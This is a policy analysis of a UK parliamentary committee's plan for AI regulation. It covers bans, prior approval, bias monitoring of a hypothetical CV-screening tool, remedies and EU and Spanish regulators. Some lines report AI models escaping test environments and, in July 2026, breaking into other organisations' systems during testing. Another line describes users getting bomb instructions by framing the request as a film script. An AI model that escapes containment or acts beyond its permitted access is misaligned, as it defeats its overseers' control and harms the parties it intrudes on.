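"Inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data" is the vaguest item. People use biometric data to unlock their phones, and the CV tool profiles every applicant. Unless the law defined "inappropriate", a police force could not tell whether its facial recognition was illegal or merely high-risk. The definition would matter greatly to public bodies, which the committee says already use AI for fraud detection, predictive policing and real-time identification of people in public places.

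The committee's ban on very powerful AI would cover the "development and provision" of systems that risked widespread harm or could escape human control. The committee's two examples were artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and superintelligence, which would far outperform them.

A ban on development is much harder to enforce than a ban on use. The regulator would have to judge a system that did not exist yet, using the developer's training plans and tests of earlier models. AGI and superintelligence have no agreed definitions, so the legal test would depend mostly on the risk of harm, which developers would dispute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that models have escaped from test environments, so a strict reading of the ban might cover models that companies already use. If the ban were read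 loosely, it might cover nothing until it was too late. Measurable triggers would help, such as how often a model escapes from a secure test environment.

Six days before the JCHR published its report, Sobel was due to present a separate bill against developing superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

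### Due diligence before release

Companies whose systems were risky but legal would have to carry out due diligence, which means finding out how a system could harm people's rights and taking steps to prevent that harm. Developers currently choose their own tests. James Drayson, who runs the British AI company Locai Labs, called this "the Wild West" when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026. He and the two other witnesses agreed that developers of foundation models should have specific obligations to avoid risks to human rights.

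For the CV tool, a regulator would need different evidence from each company:

- The developer in California would describe its training data, the biases it had tested for and any later changes to the model.
- The vendor would supply its test results, details of the past hiring decisions the tool learned from, and evidence that high scorers do the job better.
- The retailer would supply its pass mark, its procedure for human review and the largest gap in selection rates it was prepared to accept.

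The retailer should set that limit before it buys the tool, because otherwise it could choose a limit that the tool's results already met. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister who advises companies on responsible AI, told the committee that organisations need formal specifications of acceptable performance.

The most useful test before release is probably to compare pairs of CVs. A tester could take 1,000 CVs, copy each one with a single detail changed, such as the name or the postcode, and run all 2,000 through the tool. If only the names differed, a consistent gap in scores would have to come from the names. The test would miss any clue that nobody thought to change, such as a turn of phrase. A vendor that knew the test CVs in advance could adjust its tool to pass, so the regulator should keep some of them secret.

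*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) recommends compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems. This would help because vendors now have little incentive to look for bias.

Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that auditors need full access to the model, its training data and the company's internal processes. Outside testing might be enough to detect much of the bias in the CV tool, but an auditor would probably need inside access to find the cause. Developers will worry about trade secrets, so inspectors may have to work on company premises.

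Baroness Kennedy doubted that enough people have the expertise to do these audits. Serban was certain there are enough to start with the large companies. Small vendors like the one that sells the CV tool might then wait a long time for an audit, even though their products affect thousands of people.

### Prior approval

The CV tool's vendor would submit its evidence to the regulator, which could approve the tool, refuse it or approve it with conditions. For instance, it might allow employers to use the tool to rank applicants but not to reject them automatically. One approval should cover all the vendor's customers, because otherwise hundreds of employers would have to apply to use the same software.

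Much of the risk from police facial recognition depends on where a force puts its cameras and whom it adds to its watchlist, so the manufacturer and the police force should probably both need approval.

This would be stricter than the EU's AI Act, under which vendors of recruitment tools check their own compliance and do not need a regulator's permission to sell the tools. The committee still calls the Act a possible "point of departure" for due diligence.

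One serious problem with prior approval is that AI systems change after release. Serban compared developers to people patching a leaky roof with duct tape. Developers stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb, users ask for the same instructions as a scene in a film script, and the developers have to patch the model again. If each patch needed approval, developers would have to leave known faults in place while they waited. The CV tool could also change without any action by the vendor if the developer in California updated the underlying model.

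One option is to require new approval only after major changes. For the CV tool, these could include replacing the underlying model, analysing video as well as text, or using the scores to decide whom to dismiss. After a minor change, the vendor would rerun the approved tests and keep the results. It could release an urgent fix immediately and tell the regulator afterwards.

Medical-device regulators in the UK, the United States and Canada have agreed principles for a similar approach, in which a manufacturer sets out planned changes to its AI software. Minor changes can still add up to a major one, so the regulator should compare each new version with the originally approved version as well as the previous one.

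General-purpose models cause a different problem because they have no fixed use. Drayson said that an AI model for customer service has completely different risks from one for health. Approving uses would make more sense than approving models, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights report's heading "Prior approval for high-risk activities" fits that approach. A developer in California would not need approval for every possible use of its language model, but a vendor would need approval to sell a recruitment tool based on it.

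Approving AI systems for specific uses works well when somebody sells a system for a particular purpose, but badly when a recruiter pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot, because nobody will have applied for approval. The law could require employers to use only approved tools for sifting applications, but it would be hard to catch those who didn't. A regulator would also have to test frontier models separately for dangers that don't depend on what a customer intends to do, such as a model's ability to break out of a secure system.

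Queues for approval could delay useful products. Suppose the body can assess 20 systems a month but receives 25 applications. After a year, 60 applications will be waiting, which is three months' work. After two years, the wait will be six months. If a fairer CV tool is in the queue, employers will meanwhile keep using worse ones or relying on managers with their own prejudices. Delays could be especially long in the first year if systems already in use also needed approval, so Parliament might start with policing and benefits and add other uses later.

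A deadline for decisions would put pressure on the regulator, but the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would let unsafe systems through when staff were busiest, and automatic refusal would penalise companies for the regulator's delay. A limited trial might be a reasonable compromise. For example, the vendor could supply three employers and report all results until the regulator decided.

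Sandboxes could also help. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO had run one for five years and that he saw promise in having several companies work together on the same issue. An AI regulator could use this approach to examine several CV tools at once.

Approval might also make employers complacent. A retailer could treat it as proof that an AI tool is fair and stop checking its own results. Under the Bill, approval should be no defence to a discrimination claim.

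Prior approval looks worthwhile for a short list of uses where mistakes are serious and hard to put right, such as police facial recognition. The argument is weaker for CV-screening tools, because paired tests and good monitoring might catch most of the bias with less delay.

### Telling people about AI

When the retailer started using the tool, it would have to tell applicants. According to Rijo, the committee wants such notices to include "a full and comprehensible explanation" of what the AI is for. Firth-Butterfield suggested a line on the application form such as "Your application will be reviewed by AI". Adding this line would cost almost nothing, but applicants would not learn from it whether the tool ranked or rejected them.

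Serban warned that people might ignore AI notices just as they click through cookie notices. He suggested giving rejected candidates the AI's stated reason for excluding their CV, but admitted that it "may or may not be accurate". This is a serious weakness, because a language model's explanation might cite an applicant's lack of experience when her postcode had lowered the score. The regulator could require vendors to test such explanations by changing the cited factor and checking whether the score changes.

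The regulator would need more detail than applicants do, including which version of the tool the retailer used and when. Otherwise it could not trace biased results to a particular software update.

### Monitoring results

Firth-Butterfield told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that oversight should move from periodic compliance checks to "continuous assurance". Employers using the CV tool could send anonymised results to the vendor, which would report them to the regulator every three months.

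The regulator could start with the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group rate. The retailer's ratio is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.60, below the US warning level of 0.80.

The regulator would also have to allow for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true ratios reasonably consistent with the results. The table compares the retailer with one small employer and with 40 small employers that use the same tool.

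| Employer | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | 450 of 1,500 | 90 of 500 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| One small employer | 18 of 60 | 4 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.26 to 1.74 |
| 40 small employers together | 720 of 2,400 | 144 of 800 | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.70 |

The small employer's results are almost useless on their own, because they are consistent with a tool that strongly favours either white or black applicants. If one more black applicant had got through, the ratio would have risen to 0.83 and there would have been no warning.

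Suppose a fair tool selects 30% of every group. If an employer had 20 black applicants, the tool would select four or fewer of them about 24% of the time, which would set off a false alarm if 30% of white applicants were selected. If the tool was as biased as the retailer's, it would select five or more about 28% of the time, and the employer would see no warning.

Combining results from many employers solves much of this problem but can produce a disparity that doesn't exist at any single employer. Suppose one employer selects half of its 900 white and 100 black applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 100 white and 900 black applicants. Each selects white and black applicants at the same rate, but together they select 46% of the white applicants and 14% of the black applicants, a ratio of 0.30. To avoid this, the regulator would have to compare the groups within each employer first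 and then combine the comparisons.

The ratio can also understate a disparity when a system takes no action against most people. If a fraud detector clears 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity, even though people in the second group are four times as likely to face an investigation. For fraud systems, the regulator should compare the proportion of each group that the software flags.

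These calculations require employers to know their applicants' ethnicity. The law already allows employers to collect this for equality monitoring, but applicants can decline to answer, and the results may be misleading if many do. Malcolm pointed out that organisations can sometimes create more bias by minimising the data they use. An AI regulator would need to agree with the Information Commission on how much personal data a bias test justifies using.

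### Withdrawal and sanctions

If monitoring confirmed that the CV tool was biased, the regulator could order the vendor to correct it, limit what employers used it for, suspend it or withdraw it. Correction would usually be the best first step. Drayson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers can reduce bias after the initial training, for example by adding more representative data. His company retrained a Chinese model to reduce censorship, which fell from 50% to 10% on the company's own benchmark. This result is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence that a vendor could correct bias in hiring.

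Withdrawing a hiring tool would protect applicants to every employer that used it, which a settlement with one retailer would not. But the retailer might be halfway through 2,000 applications when it lost the tool, and a council that lost its benefits software might pay people late. Organisations that use high-risk systems should therefore have a plan for working without them. A mistaken withdrawal could bankrupt a small vendor, so the vendor would need a quick appeal, and any emergency suspension should have a time limit.

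Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The regulator could ban UK organisations from using it for high-risk decisions, but this would not stop individuals from misusing it. Checks before release therefore matter more for these models than for tools that run on the vendor's servers.

The committee wants strong sanctions, but fines are difficult to set. When Lord Murray asked Serban what penalties he would envisage, Serban said he did not know. If proper testing cost a vendor £40,000 a year and the regulator caught one in ten vendors that skipped it, the fine would have to exceed £400,000 to make skipping the tests more expensive on average than doing them. A fine that large might bankrupt a vendor with a turnover of £2 million.

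Increasing the chance of being caught would be better. If every vendor had to submit results each quarter, the regulator would notice a missing report immediately, and a fine a little above £40,000 could be enough. Vendors might still falsify their results, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers, as Serban recommended. Policy Connect wants every leadership team to include someone at board level who is accountable for due diligence on AI. The regulator would then know whom to question. The Bill should also stop developers from passing their fines on to customers through contracts.

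### What existing regulators can already do

The EHRC, the Information Commission and Ofcom already have some of these powers, but each can use them only within its own remit.

| Power | EHRC | Information Commission | Ofcom | JCHR's oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | When it investigates discrimination | From organisations that process personal data | From online services it regulates | From companies throughout the AI supply chain |
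| Inspect or audit | Can examine the data behind apparently discriminatory results | Can carry out compulsory audits and order technical reports | Can audit services and order expert reports | Would assess high-risk systems before release and monitor them afterwards |
| Refuse approval | No | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Fine | No | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher | Up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is higher | Could punish wrongdoing; Parliament would set the amounts |
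| Stop a system | Can ask a court to prohibit unlawful discrimination | Can order an organisation to stop processing personal data | Can ask a court to restrict access to a service | Could withdraw the system itself |

For the CV tool, the Information Commission comes closest to the proposed body, but it can stop the vendor from processing applicants' data only if it finds a breach of data-protection law. The proposed body could intervene without finding such a breach. It could also demand test results from the developer in California and bar the vendor from selling the tool until it had seen them.

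Requiring approval before use would be the biggest change. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. Had the committee's plan been in place, police forces would have needed approval before using the technology.

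## Complaints and remedies for individuals

Withdrawing the CV tool would protect future applicants but would not help the people it had already rejected. They would need what human rights law calls an effective remedy. To get one, an applicant has to find out that AI scored her CV and why it gave her a low score. She then has to reach someone who can decide whether the rejection was lawful and make the retailer reconsider her or pay compensation.

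Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a score that helps determine who gets a liver transplant. Carlo said that patients did not have full information about the score, no human oversaw it and there was no appeal. One patient, Sarah Meredith, learned about the score through her own and her family's research. She discovered that her young age counted against her and that no change in her other data would have got her an offer.

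### Where people can complain now

These are the main routes in England and Wales, with their usual time limits. An ombudsman is an official who looks into complaints free of charge, outside the courts.

| Route | Time limit | Cost to the person | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | None fixed by law | Free | An explanation or a new decision, if the deployer agrees |
| Information Commission | Normally after the deployer has had a chance to reply | Free | A view on whether the deployer broke data-protection law; no compensation |
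| Employment tribunal | Three months for discrimination, rising to six under the Employment Rights Act 2025 | No fee; each side normally pays its own lawyers | Compensation, with no upper limit for discrimination |
| County court | Six months for discrimination by a service provider; six years for most data-protection claims | Court fees; in larger claims the loser usually pays the winner's costs | Compensation or a court order |
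| Judicial review of a public body | Promptly, and within three months | Court fees; the loser usually pays the winner's costs | The court quashes the decision and the body takes it again; damages are rare |
| Public-service ombudsmen | Usually 12 months | Free | A recommendation, which public bodies usually follow |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Six months from the firm's final response | Free | An award that binds the firm if the customer accepts it |

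Mills & Reeve reports that since 19 June 2026 every organisation has had to run an internal process for data-protection complaints. The organisation must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. But the response has no fixed deadline, and the time limit for a tribunal claim keeps running.

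Suppose the retailer rejects an applicant on 1 March and she complains the same day. It replies on 10 May, and she takes the complaint to the Information Commission, which answers 90 days later, on 8 August. A three-month limit for a discrimination claim would have expired on 31 May. A six-month limit would leave her about three weeks to find a lawyer and contact Acas, the conciliation service that people must approach before making a claim.

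Most of the bodies that people think of as AI regulators cannot decide a job applicant's discrimination claim against a retailer. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the retailer or pay for the applicant's lawyer, but only a tribunal can rule that the retailer discriminated against her. Ofcom does not settle individual disputes under the Online Safety Act. The Information Commission must investigate a complaint "to the extent appropriate" and report the outcome, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal held that it need not reach a firm conclusion on every complaint. No ombudsman covers recruitment by private employers, so the applicant can get a binding decision for free only if she can run a tribunal case herself.

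Someone who is refused a loan can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can decide the case. Benefit claimants have more limited remedies. They can appeal to a free tribunal that can replace a wrong decision about their entitlement, but they cannot appeal against being selected for a fraud investigation.

Victims of sexualised deepfakes have particular difficulty getting compensation. tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs the charity Glitch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers had rejected two proposals from another committee of MPs. One would have opened the criminal injuries compensation scheme to victims of online sexual offences, and the other would have created a quick, cheap civil process like the one in British Columbia. Ministers said the Online Safety Act already served the purpose of the civil process, but she said individual redress under the Act is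 costly, hard to use and often unavailable.

### The Uber Eats courier

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To work, he had to take selfies, which facial recognition software checked against his stored photograph. He had repeated trouble with these checks, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. His solicitors, Bates Wells, say Uber Eats removed him from the platform in 2021 and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos.

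An Uber Eats driver brought an employment tribunal claim in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. According to *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024), Uber Eats asked the tribunal to dismiss the claim before a full hearing. The judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023. The tribunal listed the final hearing for November 2024, more than three years after the claim began, but the two sides settled in late March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. The tribunal therefore never tested whether the facial recognition software was biased (BCLP, *UK HR Two Minute Monthly*, 2024).

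Manjang got his account back and received a payout. Uber denied that automated facial verification had caused his temporary loss of access, and said its checks included "robust human review", according to The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*. Manjang argued that no human had been involved in his checks. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that he applied to amend his claim three times as the company revealed more about the process. He had started the claim without knowing how the verification system worked.

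This was in a sense a success for existing law, but Manjang had advantages that most people lack. He knew that software was checking his face because it kept asking him for selfies, and he had funding from the EHRC and his union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union. Mary-Ann Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he could not have afforded the case without the EHRC's support, and that he had struggled to find any process other than going to court. Even with this help, he waited about two and a half years for a settlement, which gave other couriers no ruling to rely on.

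### Who should have to prove what

One submission to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) proposed a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. Equality law already shifts the burden partway through a case, but an applicant rejected by a retailer after an AI tool scored her cannot reach that stage without the tool's selection rates. Under a full reversal, she might only have to show that the tool scored her and the retailer rejected her. The retailer would then have to prove that the tool was fair.

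The retailer may not know either, and a small employer with too few applicants to prove that its tool is fair could lose a claim even if it is. The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that deployers should not bear the burden of upstream risks that nobody has properly explained to them. But the employer chose the tool, and the risk of losing a claim would give it a good reason to demand test results before buying, if it was big enough to insist on them.

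Compulsory disclosure looks more promising, provided it applies to the company that has the evidence. Until 2014, people who suspected discrimination could send an employer a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could draw conclusions from a late or evasive answer. Parliament could revive the questionnaire for automated systems. The applicant would ask which tool the retailer used, who had tested it and how selection rates compared between groups, and the retailer could pass on to the vendor any question it could not answer. If the vendor refused to answer, the tribunal could add the vendor to the claim and presume that the missing results were unfavourable.

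The EU has adopted similar rules for defective products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume that its product was defective if the company does not comply. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a job applicant. But they show that a presumption can be limited to cases where a company refuses to disclose evidence, instead of applying in every case.

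Hooper urged the committee not to be "hoodwinked" by any claim by vendors that disclosure would expose trade secrets, since the business courts routinely deal with confidential material in separate hearings. If vendors also had to send the regulator their results every quarter, a tribunal could get the figures from the regulator, and neither the applicant nor a small employer would have to pay an expert to produce them.

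### What happened to complaints at the ICO

The JCHR's oversight body would receive concerns from the public and also concentrate on the greatest risks. The data-protection regulator has been trying to do both for years. These figures for the ICO, as it then was, come from Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit* and, for response times, from Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*:

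| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection complaints received | 39,721 | 42,315 |
| Outcomes issued | 35,332 | 36,196 |
| Complaints open at the end of the year | 9,168 | 15,810 |
| Complaints with no response within 90 days | 15.2% | 70% |

Complaints rose by only 7%, and staff dealt with slightly more of them than the year before, but the backlog kept growing. At the rate staff were working, clearing the open complaints would have taken about 95 days at the end of the first year and 159 days at the end of the second. A fairly small shortfall in the number of complaints handled was enough to push most people past the 90-day mark.

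The ICO received 76,743 complaints in 2025/26, 81% more than the year before, according to its *Performance overview*. If it had issued outcomes at the previous year's rate, its queue would have grown by about 40,000 complaints. The new duty on organisations to run their own complaints process began after that year ended. It might settle some disputes early, but Baker McKenzie says the ICO expects it to bring many more complaints.

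Under the ICO's new framework, staff assess and record every complaint but can archive lower-risk ones (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints*). They prioritise complaints that involve large numbers of people, children, serious harm or wider compliance problems. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that record volumes meant the regulator had to be "strategic". Ministers have defended the framework as a way to deal with the backlog and give people quicker outcomes (Parallel Parliament, *Information Commissioner's Office*).

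This is a reasonable way to run a regulator with a fixed budget, but it gives individuals little remedy. A complaint from one adult who lost one job opportunity would probably get low priority, however strong her case.

Erdos reports that in 2024/25 the ICO imposed two fines under the UK GDPR, compared with more than 200 each in Germany and Spain, and that the number of reprimands fell from 31 to nine. The number of fines is a crude measure, because some countries issue many small ones, and these figures predate the new framework. Still, they suggest that slower service for individuals will not automatically lead to tougher enforcement, even though the usual justification for setting priorities is that it frees staff to pursue the worst offenders.

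Complaints that nobody investigates can still be useful if staff can connect them, but at present they might not be able to. Complaints about rejections from 40 employers that use the same CV tool would look like 40 unrelated disputes, because applicants know the employer's name but not the vendor's. The notices that the JCHR wants organisations to give should therefore name the product. This would cost nothing and would let staff search for complaints about it.

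### Who should handle complaints about AI

Stephenson summed up the problem for people like Manjang in the question "who do I go to to get it resolved?" A single point of contact, which the JCHR recommends, would at least answer that question. But if it only referred people on, its usefulness would depend largely on where it sent them. It could have told Manjang about the employment tribunal, but he would still have needed a lawyer. It might send the rejected applicant to the Information Commission, which could record her complaint and close it. Parliament should also pause the time limit for tribunal claims while the body decides where a complaint belongs, because people who followed its advice to wait could otherwise lose their right to sue.

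An ombudsman would do more for the applicant. The Financial Ombudsman Service is a good model because it is free to customers, can make decisions that bind firms, and charges firms a fee for most cases, which gives them a reason to settle complaints early. An AI ombudsman could order the retailer to have a recruiter read her CV again without seeing the score. It could do this without establishing whether the model was biased, which is the expensive part. However, somebody refused a loan by an algorithm would then have two ombudsmen. It would be simpler to give the new one only the areas that have no ombudsman, starting with recruitment.

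Deciding cases one at a time works badly when the harm is spread across a group. In the CV example, the tool rejected 410 black applicants, and equal selection rates would have put 60 of them forward. Nobody can tell which 60, so each rejected black applicant had roughly a one in seven chance of having lost a place because of the bias. If one in ten of those put forward got a job paying £25,000, each rejected black applicant's expected loss over a year would be about £370. A tribunal could add something for injury to feelings, but few lawyers would take a case for that amount.

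A regulator that investigates patterns could order the retailer to reconsider all 410. The Financial Conduct Authority can already make firms set up schemes to compensate customers who have never complained, and the AI Bill could give the oversight body the same power. In its announcement, the committee said that the body could punish wrongdoing, but mentioned no power to compensate anyone.

Complaints by organisations would help a regulator to find these patterns. People can already complain to the data-protection regulator through a not-for-profit body, as LexisNexis' *Data protection complaints* notes, but the UK has not let such bodies complain without a named person's authority. Under competition law, consumer groups such as Which? can make a "super-complaint" about a whole market, and the Competition and Markets Authority has to respond within 90 days. Manjang's union has been collecting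 accounts from other workers who lost access to apps after failed face checks, and with a similar right it could put them all in one complaint. Job applicants have no union, so they would have to rely on charities, which cannot take up every cause.

The ICO's experience is a strong reason to keep the ombudsman and the regulator separate, as they are in financial services. The ombudsman would have to decide every complaint, while the regulator could choose what to investigate without leaving thousands of people waiting for a decision. The two bodies would need to share complaint records that name the product involved, so that the regulator could notice repeated complaints about the same tool and act early.

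## How AI authorities abroad are built and funded

When the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report, Alex Sobel said that nowhere in the world has "a current legislative and regulatory approach to AI that is fit for purpose". His committee had asked witnesses about other countries' approaches in October 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the UK could learn from the EU, which had passed a comprehensive law and set up a specific regulator. Sarah Kiden said it was hard to see what works elsewhere and bring it to the UK. She repeated a remark by Missy Cummings, an American professor, that it is sometimes good to be second. Kevin Fong was unsure that the UK could learn much from other countries, because his radio programme had come across many rights breaches abroad. In one, a Norwegian man asked a chatbot about himself and it told him that he had murdered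 two of his children.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and the EU began enforcing much of its AI Act in August. It is too early to tell how much harm either law prevents, but setting up an AI regulator clearly takes longer than governments expect.

### The EU's two levels

The AI Act splits enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Each country chooses its own "market surveillance authorities", which supervise most of the systems built on those models and used by employers, councils and police forces. The name comes from product safety law, where these authorities check goods on sale.

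The European Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office is part of the Commission, which appoints its head and funds it from the EU budget. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

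In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office two groups of systems to supervise, in addition to models. The first group is systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, and the second is systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. So the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, but if a vendor in Madrid builds a CV-screening tool on that model, Spain supervises the tool.

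A national authority that is worried about a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. A deadline like this is useful in any country with several regulators, because without one a request can go unanswered.

The AI Office also gained clearer powers to inspect companies on site, and it can recover its costs from a company after establishing a breach, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This saves taxpayers some money, but the income is unreliable because the office cannot predict how many breaches it will find.

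### Which duties apply after the 2026 changes

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that matter most for everyday rights. The European Union's legislators said this was mainly because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were behind schedule.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices, such as manipulating people or unfairly scoring them |
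| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers; most transparency rules, including telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (previously August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, benefits and policing |
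| 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

An EU vendor of a CV-screening tool therefore has none of the Act's high-risk duties yet. If it puts the tool on sale before December 2027, the duties will apply only if it later changes the design significantly, and until then it can keep selling the same version to new customers. This gives vendors a reason to release early and change little. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but an employer could lawfully keep using an old, untested tool for years.

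The new bans are stricter. They cover a system not designed to make sexual images if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider in the position of Grok's developer could break this rule by supplying the system, regardless of how people use it. No such ban existed in January 2026, when the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online-platform law (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

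### How Article 77 helps equality and data-protection bodies

Market surveillance authorities specialise in products, and many know little about discrimination. Article 77 of the Act connects them to the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and data-protection regulators. Each country had to publish a list of these bodies by November 2024. Ireland named nine, including its Human Rights and Equality Commission, its data-protection regulator and its children's ombudsman.

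Suppose an equality body suspects that a CV tool is biased. Under the amended text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* reproduces, it would go through these steps:

1. It asks the market surveillance authority for the documents it needs, such as the vendor's test results.
2. The authority hands them over without undue delay, and if necessary demands them from the vendor or the employer.
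3. If the documents do not settle whether anyone broke the law, the equality body makes a reasoned request for a technical test.
4. The authority organises the test within a reasonable time and involves the equality body closely.

The UK has no equivalent of steps three and four, because no British regulator has to test a product at the EHRC's request. Few equality bodies can afford engineers, so the right to use another regulator's engineers may be more valuable to them than the right to read documents.

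Before the 2026 amendment, an equality body could use Article 77 to demand documents directly from a company, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it has to go through the authority. This is an improvement in some ways, because the authority may already hold the documents and the two bodies must help each other. The new wording also adds information to what can be requested, and no longer limits requests to high-risk systems. But an authority that is short of staff, or that a government has not yet set up properly, could delay other bodies' investigations. Rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so a data-protection regulator can bypass a slow authority more easily than an equality body with weak powers.

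The EU did not postpone Article 77, but it did postpone the duty to write technical documentation for high-risk systems. An equality body that asked for a CV tool's documentation today might find that the vendor had never had to produce any. The vendor could also argue that nobody can order a test of a "high-risk" system before the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Article 77 is therefore of little practical use in recruitment until December 2027.

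### The AI Office's staff and first months

In July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A reply to a member of the European Parliament gives similar totals and says that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

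The EU AI Office's compliance and safety teams have 72 staff between them, which is few for the job. Even Ofcom, which does not supervise models, has around 60 AI specialists. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for general-purpose models alone.

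Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people, but Soares describes these posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget, which seems more accurate. The amending regulation directs the Commission to give the office adequate money and enough permanent experts, but it sets no figure and leaves the decision to the normal budget process.

So far the office has mostly done preparatory work. A voluntary code of practice shows model providers how to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels for, respectively, complaints from people and businesses, whistleblowers, and companies that build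 products on another company's model. The vendor of a CV tool could use the third channel if it could not get basic information from the developer of the underlying model. A panel of 60 independent experts advises both the office and national authorities.

The Act does not provide compensation, so a person who uses the complaints channel would still have to sue for it under their own country's law.

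The office faced its first real test before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. An association of small technology companies complained to Soares that Europe had said nothing in response. But the Commission could not formally investigate model providers until 2 August, and it does not seem to have fined any of them under the Act since.

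Politics may constrain the AI Office as much as staffing does. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has to negotiate with him on trade, so there is reason to doubt how freely the office can act, though a British regulator outside government would still face some of this pressure.

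### Spain: an agency that deals only with AI

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, looks most like the regulator people imagine when they call for one for AI. It has its own headquarters in A Coruña, and in September 2026 it advised visiting officials from Poland and Lithuania on applying the AI Act (Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026)).

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is less independent than it looks. It has its own legal personality and manages its own affairs, but it belongs to the digital ministry, according to the finance ministry's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). AESIA's start-up plan makes the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI its president, a politician who is also responsible for promoting AI in Spain. The governing board appointed the current director, Alberto Gago Fernández, from 7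 January 2026 on the president's proposal (BOE, 2026).

A Spanish government bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), would divide AI supervision among several bodies. AESIA, the country's dedicated AI regulator, would be the market surveillance authority for most high-risk uses, including recruitment. The data-protection agency, the AEPD, would supervise border control and biometric identification, and the judiciary's governing council would supervise AI in the courts. According to the bill, the EU requires supervisors in sensitive areas like these to have special guarantees of independence.

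The bill has a good solution for duties that no authority takes responsibility for. If a product regulator reports that it lacks the means to supervise AI in its sector, AESIA can temporarily take over. According to an opinion by lawyers at the AEPD, the bill also sets up a complaints procedure and a confidential reporting channel at AESIA, and lets authorities issue warnings instead of fines.
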